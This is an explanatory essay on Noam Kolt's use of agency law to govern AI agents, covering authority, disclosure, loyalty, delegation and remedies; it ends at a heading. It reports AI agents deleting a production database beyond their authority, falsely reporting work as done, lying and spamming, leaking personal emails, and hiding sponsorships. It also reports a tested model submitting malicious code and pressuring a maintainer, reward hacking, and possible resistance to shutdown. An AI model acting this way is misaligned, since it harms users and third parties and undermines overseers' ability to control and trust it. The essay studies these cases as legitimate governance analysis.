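# Agency law as a frame for governing AI agents: Noam Kolt and others

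## What is agency law, and what does Kolt use it for?

Agency law is the part of the common law (the law that judges build up case by case) that governs what happens when one person acts for another. It determines, for example, whether a shop has to honour an order its employee placed, or whether a client has to honour a settlement their lawyer made. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt uses these rules and the economics of delegation to work out what can go wrong when software carries out tasks for people, and how companies and lawmakers should respond.

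### The legal definition

The standard summary of US agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which lawyers call the Restatement. It has shaped how American courts handle the subject, though it is not legislation. Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the other person agrees to do so. The relationship is "fiduciary", which means that the person who acts must put the principal's interests first. "Legal agent" is a convenient name for someone who has agreed to act on those terms, since software engineers use "agent" to mean something quite different.

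The textbook chapter *Relationships between Principal and Agent* illustrates the elements with a property sale. Sam appoints a broker, Alberta, to find a buyer for his property, and tells her in a letter that the price may not fall below $150,000. Both have assented, Alberta is working on Sam's behalf, and Sam sets the terms. She finds Bob, who agrees to pay $160,000, and she signs the contract of sale herself. Her signature does not bind Sam, because he authorized her only to find a buyer. He can still refuse to sell, even though the price is above his minimum.

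Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter. Her *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* identifies control as what separates agency from other fiduciary relationships. A principal can give new instructions while the work is under way and can end the legal agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaches a contract between them. The parties' name for their arrangement does not determine whether it is an agency relationship. If it has the structure of one, a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties will not remove them.

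A case can also depend on someone not meeting the definition. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials had declined to. The US Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not agents of the state, because they owed California no fiduciary duties and neither the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case. They therefore had no right to defend the measure in federal court.

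An agency relationship has two kinds of consequences, which DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, call inward-looking and outward-looking. The inward-looking consequences are the duties that the principal and legal agent owe each other. The outward-looking ones are the effects of the legal agent's dealings on the principal's position towards third parties, and they can reach further than a principal expects. For instance, courts generally treat the principal as knowing what the legal agent knows, where the knowledge bears on the work. Dalley's reason for this severity, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, is that the law lets people act through others but does not let them escape the consequences of choosing to do so.

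### The economists' principal-agent problem

Economists use the word "agent" more loosely. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service and make some decisions for them. Problems arise when the two sides want different things, or when the agent knows more than the person paying.

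If Alberta earns a 5 percent commission, holding out another month for an extra $10,000 would bring Sam $9,500 and Alberta $500, so she may well prefer to close now. Sam doesn't know the market and cannot easily tell whether her advice to accept is honest. This is the principal-agent problem, and Jensen and Meckling named the resulting costs "agency costs". Their definition, reproduced in TheoryHub's *agency costs* entry, adds up what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (giving guarantees of good conduct), and the loss that remains because their interests still diverge.

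The legal and economic categories of agency overlap but are not the same. Economists treat the relationship between shareholders and those who run a company as a central case, whereas the American Law Institute says in the introduction to the Restatement that shareholders and directors are not in a true agency relationship. Some legal agents also fall outside the economic category. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that the legal definition doesn't require a contract or the delegation of decisions. A neighbour who agrees, as a favour, to place a fixed bid at an auction can be a legal agent without having any decisions to make.

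Kolt uses economic theory to explain the structure of the problem and the common law for principles to deal with it. In Sam's case, economic theory predicts that Alberta will be tempted to settle early, while the common law requires her to act for Sam's benefit and tell him facts that matter to his decision. Both start from the principal's difficulty in supervising the agent. If Sam supervised every telephone call Alberta made, he would gain little by having her sell the property for him.

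### AI agents and Kolt's article

Kolt uses "AI agent" to mean an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Developers build one by combining a language model, the kind of system that powers a chatbot, with software that lets it break a large task into steps, store and look up information, and use outside tools such as search engines or payment services. Kolt compares ordinary language models, which produce content when asked, to copilots, and AI agents to autopilots.

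Kolt's examples are now dated. AutoGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, could do market research and order takeaway food, though not very reliably, and it needed the user's consent for certain actions. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, typed and clicked in a web browser to buy groceries or book flights. By November 2026, the software company Replit (2026) offered an agent that buys supplies and runs Google advertisements for its customers' businesses, while the business owner controls the spending.

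Kolt insists that such systems are actors and no longer tools. Eliza Mik, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell, admired it but asked when a tool becomes an actor and whether autonomy is a matter of degree. Kolt's definition leaves this unclear because it sets no threshold for "limited" human involvement. Replit's agent, which makes purchases within a budget someone else controls, could plausibly count as either a tool or an actor. This would be a serious gap for a lawyer who wanted to attach legal consequences to the word "agent". It matters less for Kolt's purpose of finding where delegation goes wrong, since a partly autonomous system can raise the same difficulties in a milder form.

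The article took more than two years to reach print. Kolt, an assistant professor of law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, posted it on SSRN, a repository for working papers, in April 2024. A version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2025, which is one reason people often cite it as a 2025 paper. The *Notre Dame Law Review* published the final text in 2026, in volume 101, starting at page 335.

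It has four parts. Kolt opens with a primer on the technology and then argues for three claims, one to a part:

- Economics and agency law together help to identify and describe the problems that AI agents cause. Kolt discusses four: unequal information, the extent of an agent's authority, loyalty, and the handing on of work to other agents.
- The usual remedies for such problems might not be effective. Incentives, monitoring and penalties grew up around people, and AI agents make decisions that nobody can readily interpret, at a speed and scale that no human agent matches.
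- Governing AI agents therefore requires new technical and legal infrastructure, which Kolt organises around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

The second claim limits the first. If agency law describes the problems well but its remedies fail, then it is mainly useful for diagnosing them, and much of the support for the third part of the argument has to come from outside agency law.

### What earlier writers had done

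Lawyers were writing about software agents long before any worked well. Kolt traces the discussion to Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, in which Solum considered the then purely theoretical question of whether an AI system could be a legal person. Many later writers considered the more commercial question of whether a program could make a binding contract for its user. The fullest treatment is Samir Chopra and Laurence White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), in which they argue that agency law should cover such programs.

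The work closest to Kolt's is *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Hadfield. It treats the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, as a principal-agent problem. Designers of some systems specify a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to score highly. OpenAI rewarded one such system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle around targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

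Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared a faulty reward function to an incomplete contract. Nobody drafting a contract can foresee every circumstance, and spelling out even the foreseeable ones costs money. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, with no mention of what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Law and custom supply the missing terms in contracts between people. An AI system lacks that background unless somebody builds it in, and the two proposed research on how to do that.

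They did not discuss agency law, and they wrote before developers began building agents from large language models. Kolt claims to be the first to combine the economic theory with the common law doctrine, and to do so with these newer systems in mind. The claim is fair but rather narrow, because the idea that law can fill gaps in a machine's instructions had already appeared in 2018. Kolt adds a particular body of law, with worked-out rules on how to read a principal's instructions and what to do when those instructions don't cover a situation.

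### A lens for looking at software

Kolt uses agency law only "as an analytic lens", borrowing its structures and vocabulary to describe a problem. The article does not directly examine whether the law applies to AI agents. A reader can accept that loyalty is a useful name for something an AI shopping assistant should have without believing that the assistant owes anyone a legal duty.

The caution is warranted because the Restatement's drafters, in comment e to § 1.04, took the position that software can be neither principal nor agent in the common law sense. Only a person can be either. In Powell's account of the section, persons are individuals, government bodies, and organisations or other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A company qualifies because corporate law gives it that capacity. Animals and inanimate objects do not qualify, and the drafters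 grouped software with them: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

In a footnote, Kolt reads the passage's words "at present" as suggesting that advances in technology could lead to a different rule. He also notes that the drafters cited only one article in support, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and left out earlier scholarship that favoured the opposite view. Powell, who wants the law to recognise autonomous systems as persons, also reads "at present" as allowing the rule to change.

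The two words may suggest more room for change than there is. The test in § 1.04 is the capacity to hold rights and bear duties, and software does not acquire that by becoming more capable. A legislature or a court would have to confer it, though better technology could give them a reason to. Kolt does not need the rule to change, and says the apparent consensus is that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law.

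Kolt uses agency law for more than description. When he discusses liability, he models new rules for those who build and use AI agents on the Restatement's rules about when a principal must pay for harm. Like Kolt, Desai and Riedl (2026) are unwilling to apply agency law directly. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they instead treat it as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to satisfy it.

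### The million-dollar instruction

Kolt makes the difficulties concrete with a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) suggested judging an AI system by what it could achieve in the world. The system would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months by designing products, dealing with manufacturers, negotiating contracts and running marketing campaigns. Suleyman expected that a human would still approve various points, open the bank account and sign the documents.

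Kolt imagines a user giving that instruction to an AI agent and asks what it actually permits:

- May the agent use any platform it likes, or are there limits that the user did not state?
- Must it report on what it is doing or come back for consent, and if so, when and how often?
- May it pass some of the work to other agents, human or artificial?
- How can the user check that it is behaving safely and ethically, and step in if it is not?
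- Who should be liable when somebody suffers harm?

The instruction also leaves out which transactions the agent may enter, which customers it may approach, and how it may advertise. Sam's letter to Alberta was far more modest, but a dispute could still arise over who was entitled to sign.

People have since tried versions of this. *World's first AI store manager*, a September 2026 episode of Kim Komando's technology show, described an AI agent named Luna that received $100,000, signed a lease, bargained with suppliers and hired human staff for a shop in San Francisco. Signing was one of the steps that Suleyman had kept for a human. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report from the local news site SFGATE that the shop had no customers and was losing money quickly.

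A smaller trial is more informative about the instruction itself. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs describes giving an agent a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours in July 2026, with the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent brought in no new revenue, and the company reported that the agent had lied and sent spam in the attempt. This was a single run with a model from the middle of the year, so it is weak evidence of what AI agents can earn. But the prompt set no limits on how the agent could pursue growth, and few owners would think they had to tell a human manager not to lie.

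## Which problems of AI agents does agency law make clearer?

Agency law has a rule for each of the four problems Kolt discusses. The rules help most with authority, where they distinguish what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. They help much less with disclosure, because it is hard to establish what an AI agent knows.

### Telling the principal what matters

Users of AI agents lack information, as Sam did with his broker. According to Kolt, a user can't easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant will manage a specialised business task, or afterwards whether it did the job effectively and ethically.

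Section 8.11 of the Restatement imposes a duty to inform. Legal agents must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that they know or should know, if they know the principal would want them or if the facts are material to their duties. They must also disclose their own breaches of duty, and in a dispute they must show that they disclosed enough.

Suppose the AI agent with the $1 million target has spent $60,000 of its $100,000 on phone chargers, and then finds that the retail platform has banned a similar charger as a fire risk. A human manager would have to tell the owner, who might well want to stop, but would not have to report every change in the price of cardboard boxes. This partly answers how often an AI agent should report. The duty depends on how much a fact matters, so a weekly summary would not be enough if the bad news came on the first day.

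The words "knows" and "should know" are harder to apply to AI agents. Kolt says that what knowledge an AI agent retains, and whether it communicates that knowledge accurately, are open scientific questions. Some earlier legal writers avoided the problem by describing software as a machine that merely responds to its programming, which leaves little room for dishonesty. Kolt considers that description outdated because AI systems can now deceive people, withhold information strategically and flatter their users.

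Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go further and argue that AI agents cannot reliably fulfil the duty at all. They cite evidence that models often express high confidence in wrong answers. They also cite two studies of how models report on their own work. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a model's written reasoning could leave out what had influenced its answer, such as the position of the correct option in the example questions. Bai and colleagues (2026) found that the same model could use up to 30 times as much text processing on one run of a coding task as on another, and that leading models underestimated their own usage. A user who relied on such an estimate could face a much larger bill than expected.

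Agents also report work as finished when it is not. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in realistic settings for three weeks in February 2026. In several cases, the agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. In one case that Cheong and colleagues describe, an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Cheong and colleagues do not think the agent meant to deceive.

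A test based on what the agent believed fails in that case, but a test based on what it should have known still works, because the names were available in the session. Kolt cites an argument by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that the law can apply objective standards to software that has no intentions. A court taking that approach would compare the agent's report with what a reasonable agent holding the same records would have reported, so it would not need to decide what the agent "really" knew.

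Someone would still have to decide what counts as reasonable for software. Brokers and lawyers have such a standard, built up through licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes, but Cheong and colleagues find nothing comparable for AI agents. Performance benchmarks rank models against each other, but a court can't use a high rank to decide whether an agent should have mentioned the banned charger.

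### What the agent may do

Under section 8.09, a legal agent must stay within their actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 2.02 extends that authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Since instructions are rarely complete, comment f to that section requires the legal agent to interpret them and reasonably infer what the principal wants. Principals sometimes leave gaps deliberately, perhaps because they trust the legal agent's training or see no way to list every situation in advance.

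Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, described the underlying risk in 1983. A principal grants power for certain purposes, but the recipient can use it for others. A user might give an AI agent $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million on a retail platform. The agent needs access to the money to buy inventory and advertising, but the same access would let it put the full amount into cryptocurrency. That could conceivably reach the target, but it is plainly outside the agent's authority because the user specified a retail platform.

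Whether the agent may sign a five-year warehouse lease is less obvious. A shop needs somewhere to keep its stock, and the instruction doesn't forbid a lease. But the user asked for a result within a few months and provided a fixed sum, so a reasonable reader would infer that they did not want to pay rent for years. The agent should choose short-term storage or ask the user before signing a lease.

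Agency law sometimes requires a legal agent to ask for clarification, but every question takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save. Kolt sees promise in training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, since such agents are more likely to ask. Riedl and Desai, who treat agency law as a specification for engineers, compare implied authority with the alignment problem in an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), since both involve acting on an imperfect statement of the goal. The comparison does not settle how much doubt should make an agent stop. A sensible rule would also depend on how much damage a wrong guess could do and whether anyone could undo it.

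### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it came across a mismatch in login credentials.

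The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, which it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. The Verge reported in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* that the data was eventually recovered.

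The agent was able to delete the volume because Railway's system accepted the token for that purpose. Whether it had authority to do so depends on whether it could reasonably believe, from what PocketOS had said and done, that PocketOS wanted the volume deleted. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it was working on a test system. Crane had kept a token for managing domains, but that did not indicate consent to using it on a database.

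A written rule also prohibited the agent from running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and the agent sent its deletion command to Railway, so the rule did not literally apply. Under comment f, that reading does not excuse the deletion, because someone who forbids irreversible changes to their code does not want an agent to delete their database without being asked.

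The agent wrote, in an explanation that Crane published, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A human engineer who deleted the volume on that guess would have lacked authority, because it is not reasonable to take an irreversible step on an assumption that one could easily verify. If the volume had been a disposable one for testing, deleting it might have been authorized as incidental to repairing the test system.

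The Verge advised readers to treat details from the chatbot's own account with caution. Turpin's results support that advice, since a model's after-the-fact explanation may not describe what produced its actions. Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, was not a neutral witness either. But the argument that the agent lacked authority does not depend on its "confession", because it rests on the token's purpose and the fact that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

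TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway did not offer tokens limited to particular operations, and its interface did not require confirmation before a deletion. As Frankel's point explains, this mattered so much because PocketOS had granted a narrow power but the token carried a far wider one.

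Agency law is less helpful to businesses that receive an AI agent's requests. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, point out that an AI agent typically presents credentials its user has shared, so it looks like the user. A bank or shop cannot tell where the user's permission ends. The rule about reasonable interpretation binds the agent, but does not by itself let anyone else see the limits of its authority.

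### Whose side the agent is on

Staying within one's authority is not enough for a legal agent. Section 8.01 sets out the fiduciary duty of loyalty, and the sections that follow turn it into four prohibitions. Each could arise in the $1 million task:

| Section | What a legal agent may not do | A comparable failure in the $1 million task |
|---|---|---|
| 8.02 | Take a material benefit from the principal's transactions | The developer collects a secret commission from the manufacturer that the AI agent chooses |
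| 8.03 | Support the other side in a transaction | The AI agent negotiates for the user while also serving the manufacturer |
| 8.04 | Compete with the principal or help competitors | The AI agent sends customers to a rival shop that the developer owns |
| 8.05 | Use the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes | The developer trains a new model on the user's sales records without consent |

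In these examples a company benefits, not the software. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But private, for-profit companies develop the most advanced agents, and Kolt sees no reason to expect such products to be loyal only to their users.

Genasci Smith and colleagues give Amazon as an example. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which makes recommendations from a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon gains from keeping customers in its app and learning what they buy elsewhere, and does not tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Amazon therefore has a conflict of interest, but this does not prove that it has acted on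 it.

There is more direct evidence that a company could turn a model against its users' interests. Wu and colleagues (2026), whose work Cheong and colleagues summarise, tested 23 language models on commercial recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. Some also promoted payday loans when their system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) directed them to. The models did this mainly by leaving out information and framing the options selectively, which a shopper would find hard to notice.

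Outsiders can also turn an AI agent against its user. Cheong and colleagues recount that in the *Agents of Chaos* trials, agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other personal information to someone who was not their owner but had made the request sound urgent. A human might do this for a bribe or a favour, but the AI agents did it because they had no reliable way to distinguish their owner's instructions from other text they received. In the $1 million task, a manufacturer could exploit the same weakness by hiding a line on its website telling AI agents to accept the list price. The duty of loyalty correctly identifies the harm in such cases, but it developed to restrain temptation, which is not the cause here.

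Kolt draws two lessons from the law of loyalty. Users may not know that a conflict of interest exists, so the law has to expose it before it causes harm. Users also cannot write instructions covering every way an agent might act against them, and a general duty means they don't have to. Kolt discusses several proposals for applying these ideas to AI agents, including a duty to tell users about facts that might create a conflict and a duty of confidentiality, which would bar an agent from disclosing information against the user's interests.

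Kolt also suggests a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, adapted from work by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog on privacy law. The AI agent would have to justify how its actions served the user. If it bought chargers from a manufacturer that pays the agent's developer a commission, the starting assumption would be that the choice was disloyal. The agent should carry this burden because the user never saw the other offers. But language models can easily produce plausible justifications that don't reflect how they reached a decision, so a record of the competing prices would be better evidence than the agent's explanation.

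Kolt mostly describes these duties as owed by AI agents, but Genasci Smith and colleagues would place a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, because software has no assets to pay for a breach. They think the common law alone is unlikely to impose this duty, since users don't control those companies in the way agency law requires. They therefore treat agency law as a template for a duty that a statute or regulation would have to impose.

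### Can loyalty be undivided?

Some critics think an AI agent cannot be undividedly loyal. An early version of the argument, *Agents Aren't Agents*, was an anonymous submission to the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. Inyoung Cheong, a postdoctoral scholar at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, hosts it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* appears to be the later version, and is still a preprint, with seven named authors including Robert Mahari and Alex Pentland.

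Both versions start from the fact that several parties shape what an AI agent does. One company trains the underlying model, a host may add instructions, and a developer supplies further prompts and tools. The user then makes a request, but the developer's prompts generally prevail if the two conflict. The law requires a human agent to set aside their own interests for the principal's. An AI agent, on this view, has no conduct apart from the rules these parties impose, so its loyalty is already divided. If its makers removed every rule except the user's, they would get what O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) call an "AI henchman", which carries out orders even when they are illegal or harmful.

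The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion, because not every outside rule divides an agent's loyalty. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself describes a seller who wants a crack in a house left out of the disclosure forms. A human agent who refuses to omit it isn't betraying the seller, since section 8.09 covers only lawful instructions. An AI agent that refuses because of a safety rule isn't disloyal either. A hidden instruction to favour an advertiser's products does divide the agent's loyalty, because it uses the agent's position against the person relying on it. A developer could keep the safety rule and drop the advertising instruction, so an agent under shared control can still be loyal in the sense that agency law requires.

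The critics' case is stronger on what users can see. A user often cannot tell whether an agent behaved oddly because of a safety rule, a commercial interest or a technical fault. Providers can also use their terms of service to narrow the duties they owe, and courts generally uphold such changes if the principal consents. California regulates talent agencies directly rather than leaving their duties to contract, requiring them to hold a state licence and barring them from splitting their fees with employers. Users have no comparable protection for most of the work AI agents do, such as managing email or creating content.

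*Agents Aren't Agents* also points out that the person using an AI agent is not always its principal, which users could easily miss. Someone who asks an airline's own AI agent for a flight under $300 is at most a third party dealing with the airline, and has no more reason to expect loyalty from its software than from its sales staff. The user in the $1 million example has a better claim to loyalty, because the AI agent is supposed to work for them.

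In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) accepts that the "shadow principals" behind AI agents undermine the goals of agency law and that the law's present tools cannot deal with them. But Lee would rework those tools rather than abandon them. For loyalty, reworking them seems better, since the four prohibitions still describe what a user has reason to fear from the companies behind an agent.

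### Passing the work on

An AI agent trying to make $1 million would probably not do everything itself. AutoGPT, an early system that Kolt gives as an example, could already create further agents to help with a task, and researchers testing GPT-4 used it to recruit a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out of websites. The Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom a legal agent appoints to do work that the legal agent had agreed to do for the principal. A delivery firm that the shop pays to carry parcels may be a service provider rather than a subagent, and the roles are often unclear, according to the Restatement.

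A legal agent generally may not appoint subagents. Comment c to section 3.15 allows it if the legal agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. The comment also allows it in an emergency, when the legal agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

The $1 million instruction doesn't mention helpers. But the user has asked for a whole business within a few months and could hardly expect one agent to do all the design, bargaining and marketing, so there is a fair case that the user implicitly consented to routine help. It would be much harder to infer consent to giving another agent control of the bank account. The emergency exception would apply less often than the speed of software might suggest, because an AI agent can message its user at any hour. If fraudulent orders were draining the account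 at 3 a.m. and the user did not answer, the agent could bring in a security specialist to stop them, but the emergency would not justify having another agent renegotiate the supply contracts.

Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well, and how it should handle a conflict between them. Section 3.15 of the Restatement gives some guidance. As *Agents Aren't Agents* summarises it, a subagent must put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. Routine reports can therefore go to the appointing agent, so the user doesn't have to read messages from twenty subagents. But if a subagent handling the accounts finds that the appointing agent has been hiding losses, it should tell the user directly, which requires a channel that the appointing agent does not control.

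*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for AI agents that pass work to other agents or to people. It covers the roles, limits and intentions that should accompany a task, and the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Agency law suggests using the word "transfer" with care, because a human agent who appoints a subagent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

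That safeguard fails when the appointing agent is software, because an AI agent cannot compensate anyone for its subagent's mistakes. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the company providing the service would have to count as the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI agents do. This is simplest when one company runs all the agents. If the user's AI agent hires another company's agent, which hires a third, the user has no obvious person to hold responsible under section 3.15.

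## Where does the comparison with human agents break down?

Agency law can identify what went wrong when an AI agent deletes a database or conceals a sponsor. It is less clear how the law could make the agent behave better, because its remedies work on people who have something to lose. Kolt groups the remedies by when they apply: incentives before the work starts, monitoring during it, and enforcement afterwards. He doubts that any of them transfers directly to software.

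### Incentives for software

A broker on commission earns more when the client gets a better price, and a broker who cheats can expect a lawsuit. Robert Sitkoff, a fiduciary law scholar whom Kolt quotes, considers deterrence the core function of fiduciary duties. Legal agents serve the principal because they may have to pay later if they don't.

That threat does not deter software that is indifferent to paying. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey observed that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", which need not include money. A developer could program an AI agent to care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. An agent with its own money to protect would have a reason to pick the manufacturer that paid it best. Kolt sees a similar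 danger in making prison a meaningful threat, since an agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

These objections apply to incentives aimed at the software, but the companies behind it care about money. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents to take reputation into account. He also notes Solum's point that corporations raise a similar difficulty. Nobody can imprison a corporation, but the law can still influence the people who run it. Since incentives don't work on the software, there is reason to aim them at someone else, which makes the allocation of liability more important.

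### Supervision and shutdown

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a principal chooses an agent for specialised knowledge, and so can never hope to check the agent's work completely. Kolt expects AI agents to be even harder to monitor than human ones because they work at great speed and scale, and may take on tasks, such as running an online shop, in which good decisions are hard to tell from bad ones.

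Close human supervision also defeats the purpose of delegating. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price say it is circular to ask humans to monitor systems that are meant to outperform them. A user who approves every order in the $1 million task has taken back much of the work. Even a watchful user might have been too slow to stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

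A second AI agent could monitor the first and keep up with it, and researchers are working on this approach, called "scalable oversight". Kolt calls it promising but potentially perilous. The monitor may have the same weaknesses as the agent it watches, and people may trust the pair more than they should. Monitoring only detects problems, so something else has to stop or correct them.

A principal can respond to an agent's misconduct by ending the relationship, seeking legal penalties or damaging the agent's reputation. Only ending the relationship can work directly on software, because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. For example, a user can cut off an AI agent's access by revoking its passwords.

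Kolt has two concerns about termination. Shutting down an agent could be very costly if a business depends on it, though the same is true of dismissing the only employee who understands the accounts. The agent might also resist. The papers he cites for this, from 2015 and 2017, are theoretical, but they point to a real difference from the human case. A principal can end a legal agent's authority simply by telling them, and an agent who carries on risks a lawsuit, whereas the user of an AI agent has to make sure that the shutdown works.

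### Lack of competence or bad motives?

Kolt also argues that incentives often target the wrong problem. Incentives are meant to correct bad motives, such as those of a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. But an AI customer service agent that misstates company policy when asked an unfamiliar question lacks competence, which paying it more would not fix.

Anthropic's Project Vend experiment supports this claim. In 2025 the company had its Claude model run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to demand, but lost money over the month. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to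 deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Giving Claude a share of the profits would probably not have helped, since it already had profit as its goal and gained nothing from the discounts.

Anthropic repeated the experiment some months later with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Results improved substantially in Anthropic's offices, but in a trial at the Wall Street Journal the system ordered live fish, gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000. Supervision by another AI agent was evidently not enough once the customers changed. These were 2025 models, however, and such failures should become rarer as models improve.

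In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Incompetence does not explain this behaviour. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. It ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour.

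The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

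Kolt says only that the problem is "often" one of competence, so the test does not refute him. But his contrast leaves out capable agents that do wrong while pursuing a task, even with nothing to gain for themselves. The agent that lied and sent spam to promote an iPhone app may be a milder example. People do this too, as when a salesman lies to meet his employer's target, but he can at least fear dismissal or prosecution.

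### Desai and Riedl's engineering answer

Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt about where to find remedies. They think penalties and rewards suit people better than software, so they want developers to use technical means to meet the specification that the two draw from agency law.

Much of their case rests on application programming interfaces (APIs), which define how one program can make requests of another. A language model on its own only produces text. To buy something, an AI agent typically sends a request to a shop's API, and the shop's system then sends one to the bank or card company. The shop can refuse the purchase, and so can the bank or card company.

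Desai and Riedl imagine a historian, Marla, who asks an agent to buy books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare copy for $24 million, a price that a book about flies reached on Amazon in 2011. It places the order, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. For smaller purchases, she can set up alerts and dispute charges afterwards. Shops can also turn away an agent whose orders lead to too many returns, which gives its developer a commercial reason to reduce errors.

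Desai and Riedl would also change how developers train models. Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, using ratings of their responses from people or other models. Desai and Riedl argue that this does not make an agent loyal. Suppose a user asks for a record player under $450, and the agent pays $350 for one that another shop sells for $300. The user gets a suitable machine within budget, but not the best deal. The agent may have chosen the more expensive shop because that shop pays the developer a commission, or because the shop opposes animal cruelty and the agent's training favours that cause.

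Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to train agents to be loyal and to disclose when they are acting for a user. Loyalty to the user would sometimes require changing whose instructions take priority. In its published rules of February 2025, OpenAI told its models to put the instructions of the deploying platform and the developer before the user's. Desai and Riedl would keep protections against harmful requests, but want further work on when the user's interests should come first.

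Finally, Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain their decisions. A user might tell an agent to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m., then receive a $150 courier bill when a $75 service was available. The agent could explain that it relied on the urgency and the lack of a price limit. This would help the user judge whether the choice was within the agent's implied authority, and give clearer instructions next time. Desai and Riedl also suggest that the agent explain its plan before any irreversible action, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding.

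### What the safeguards miss

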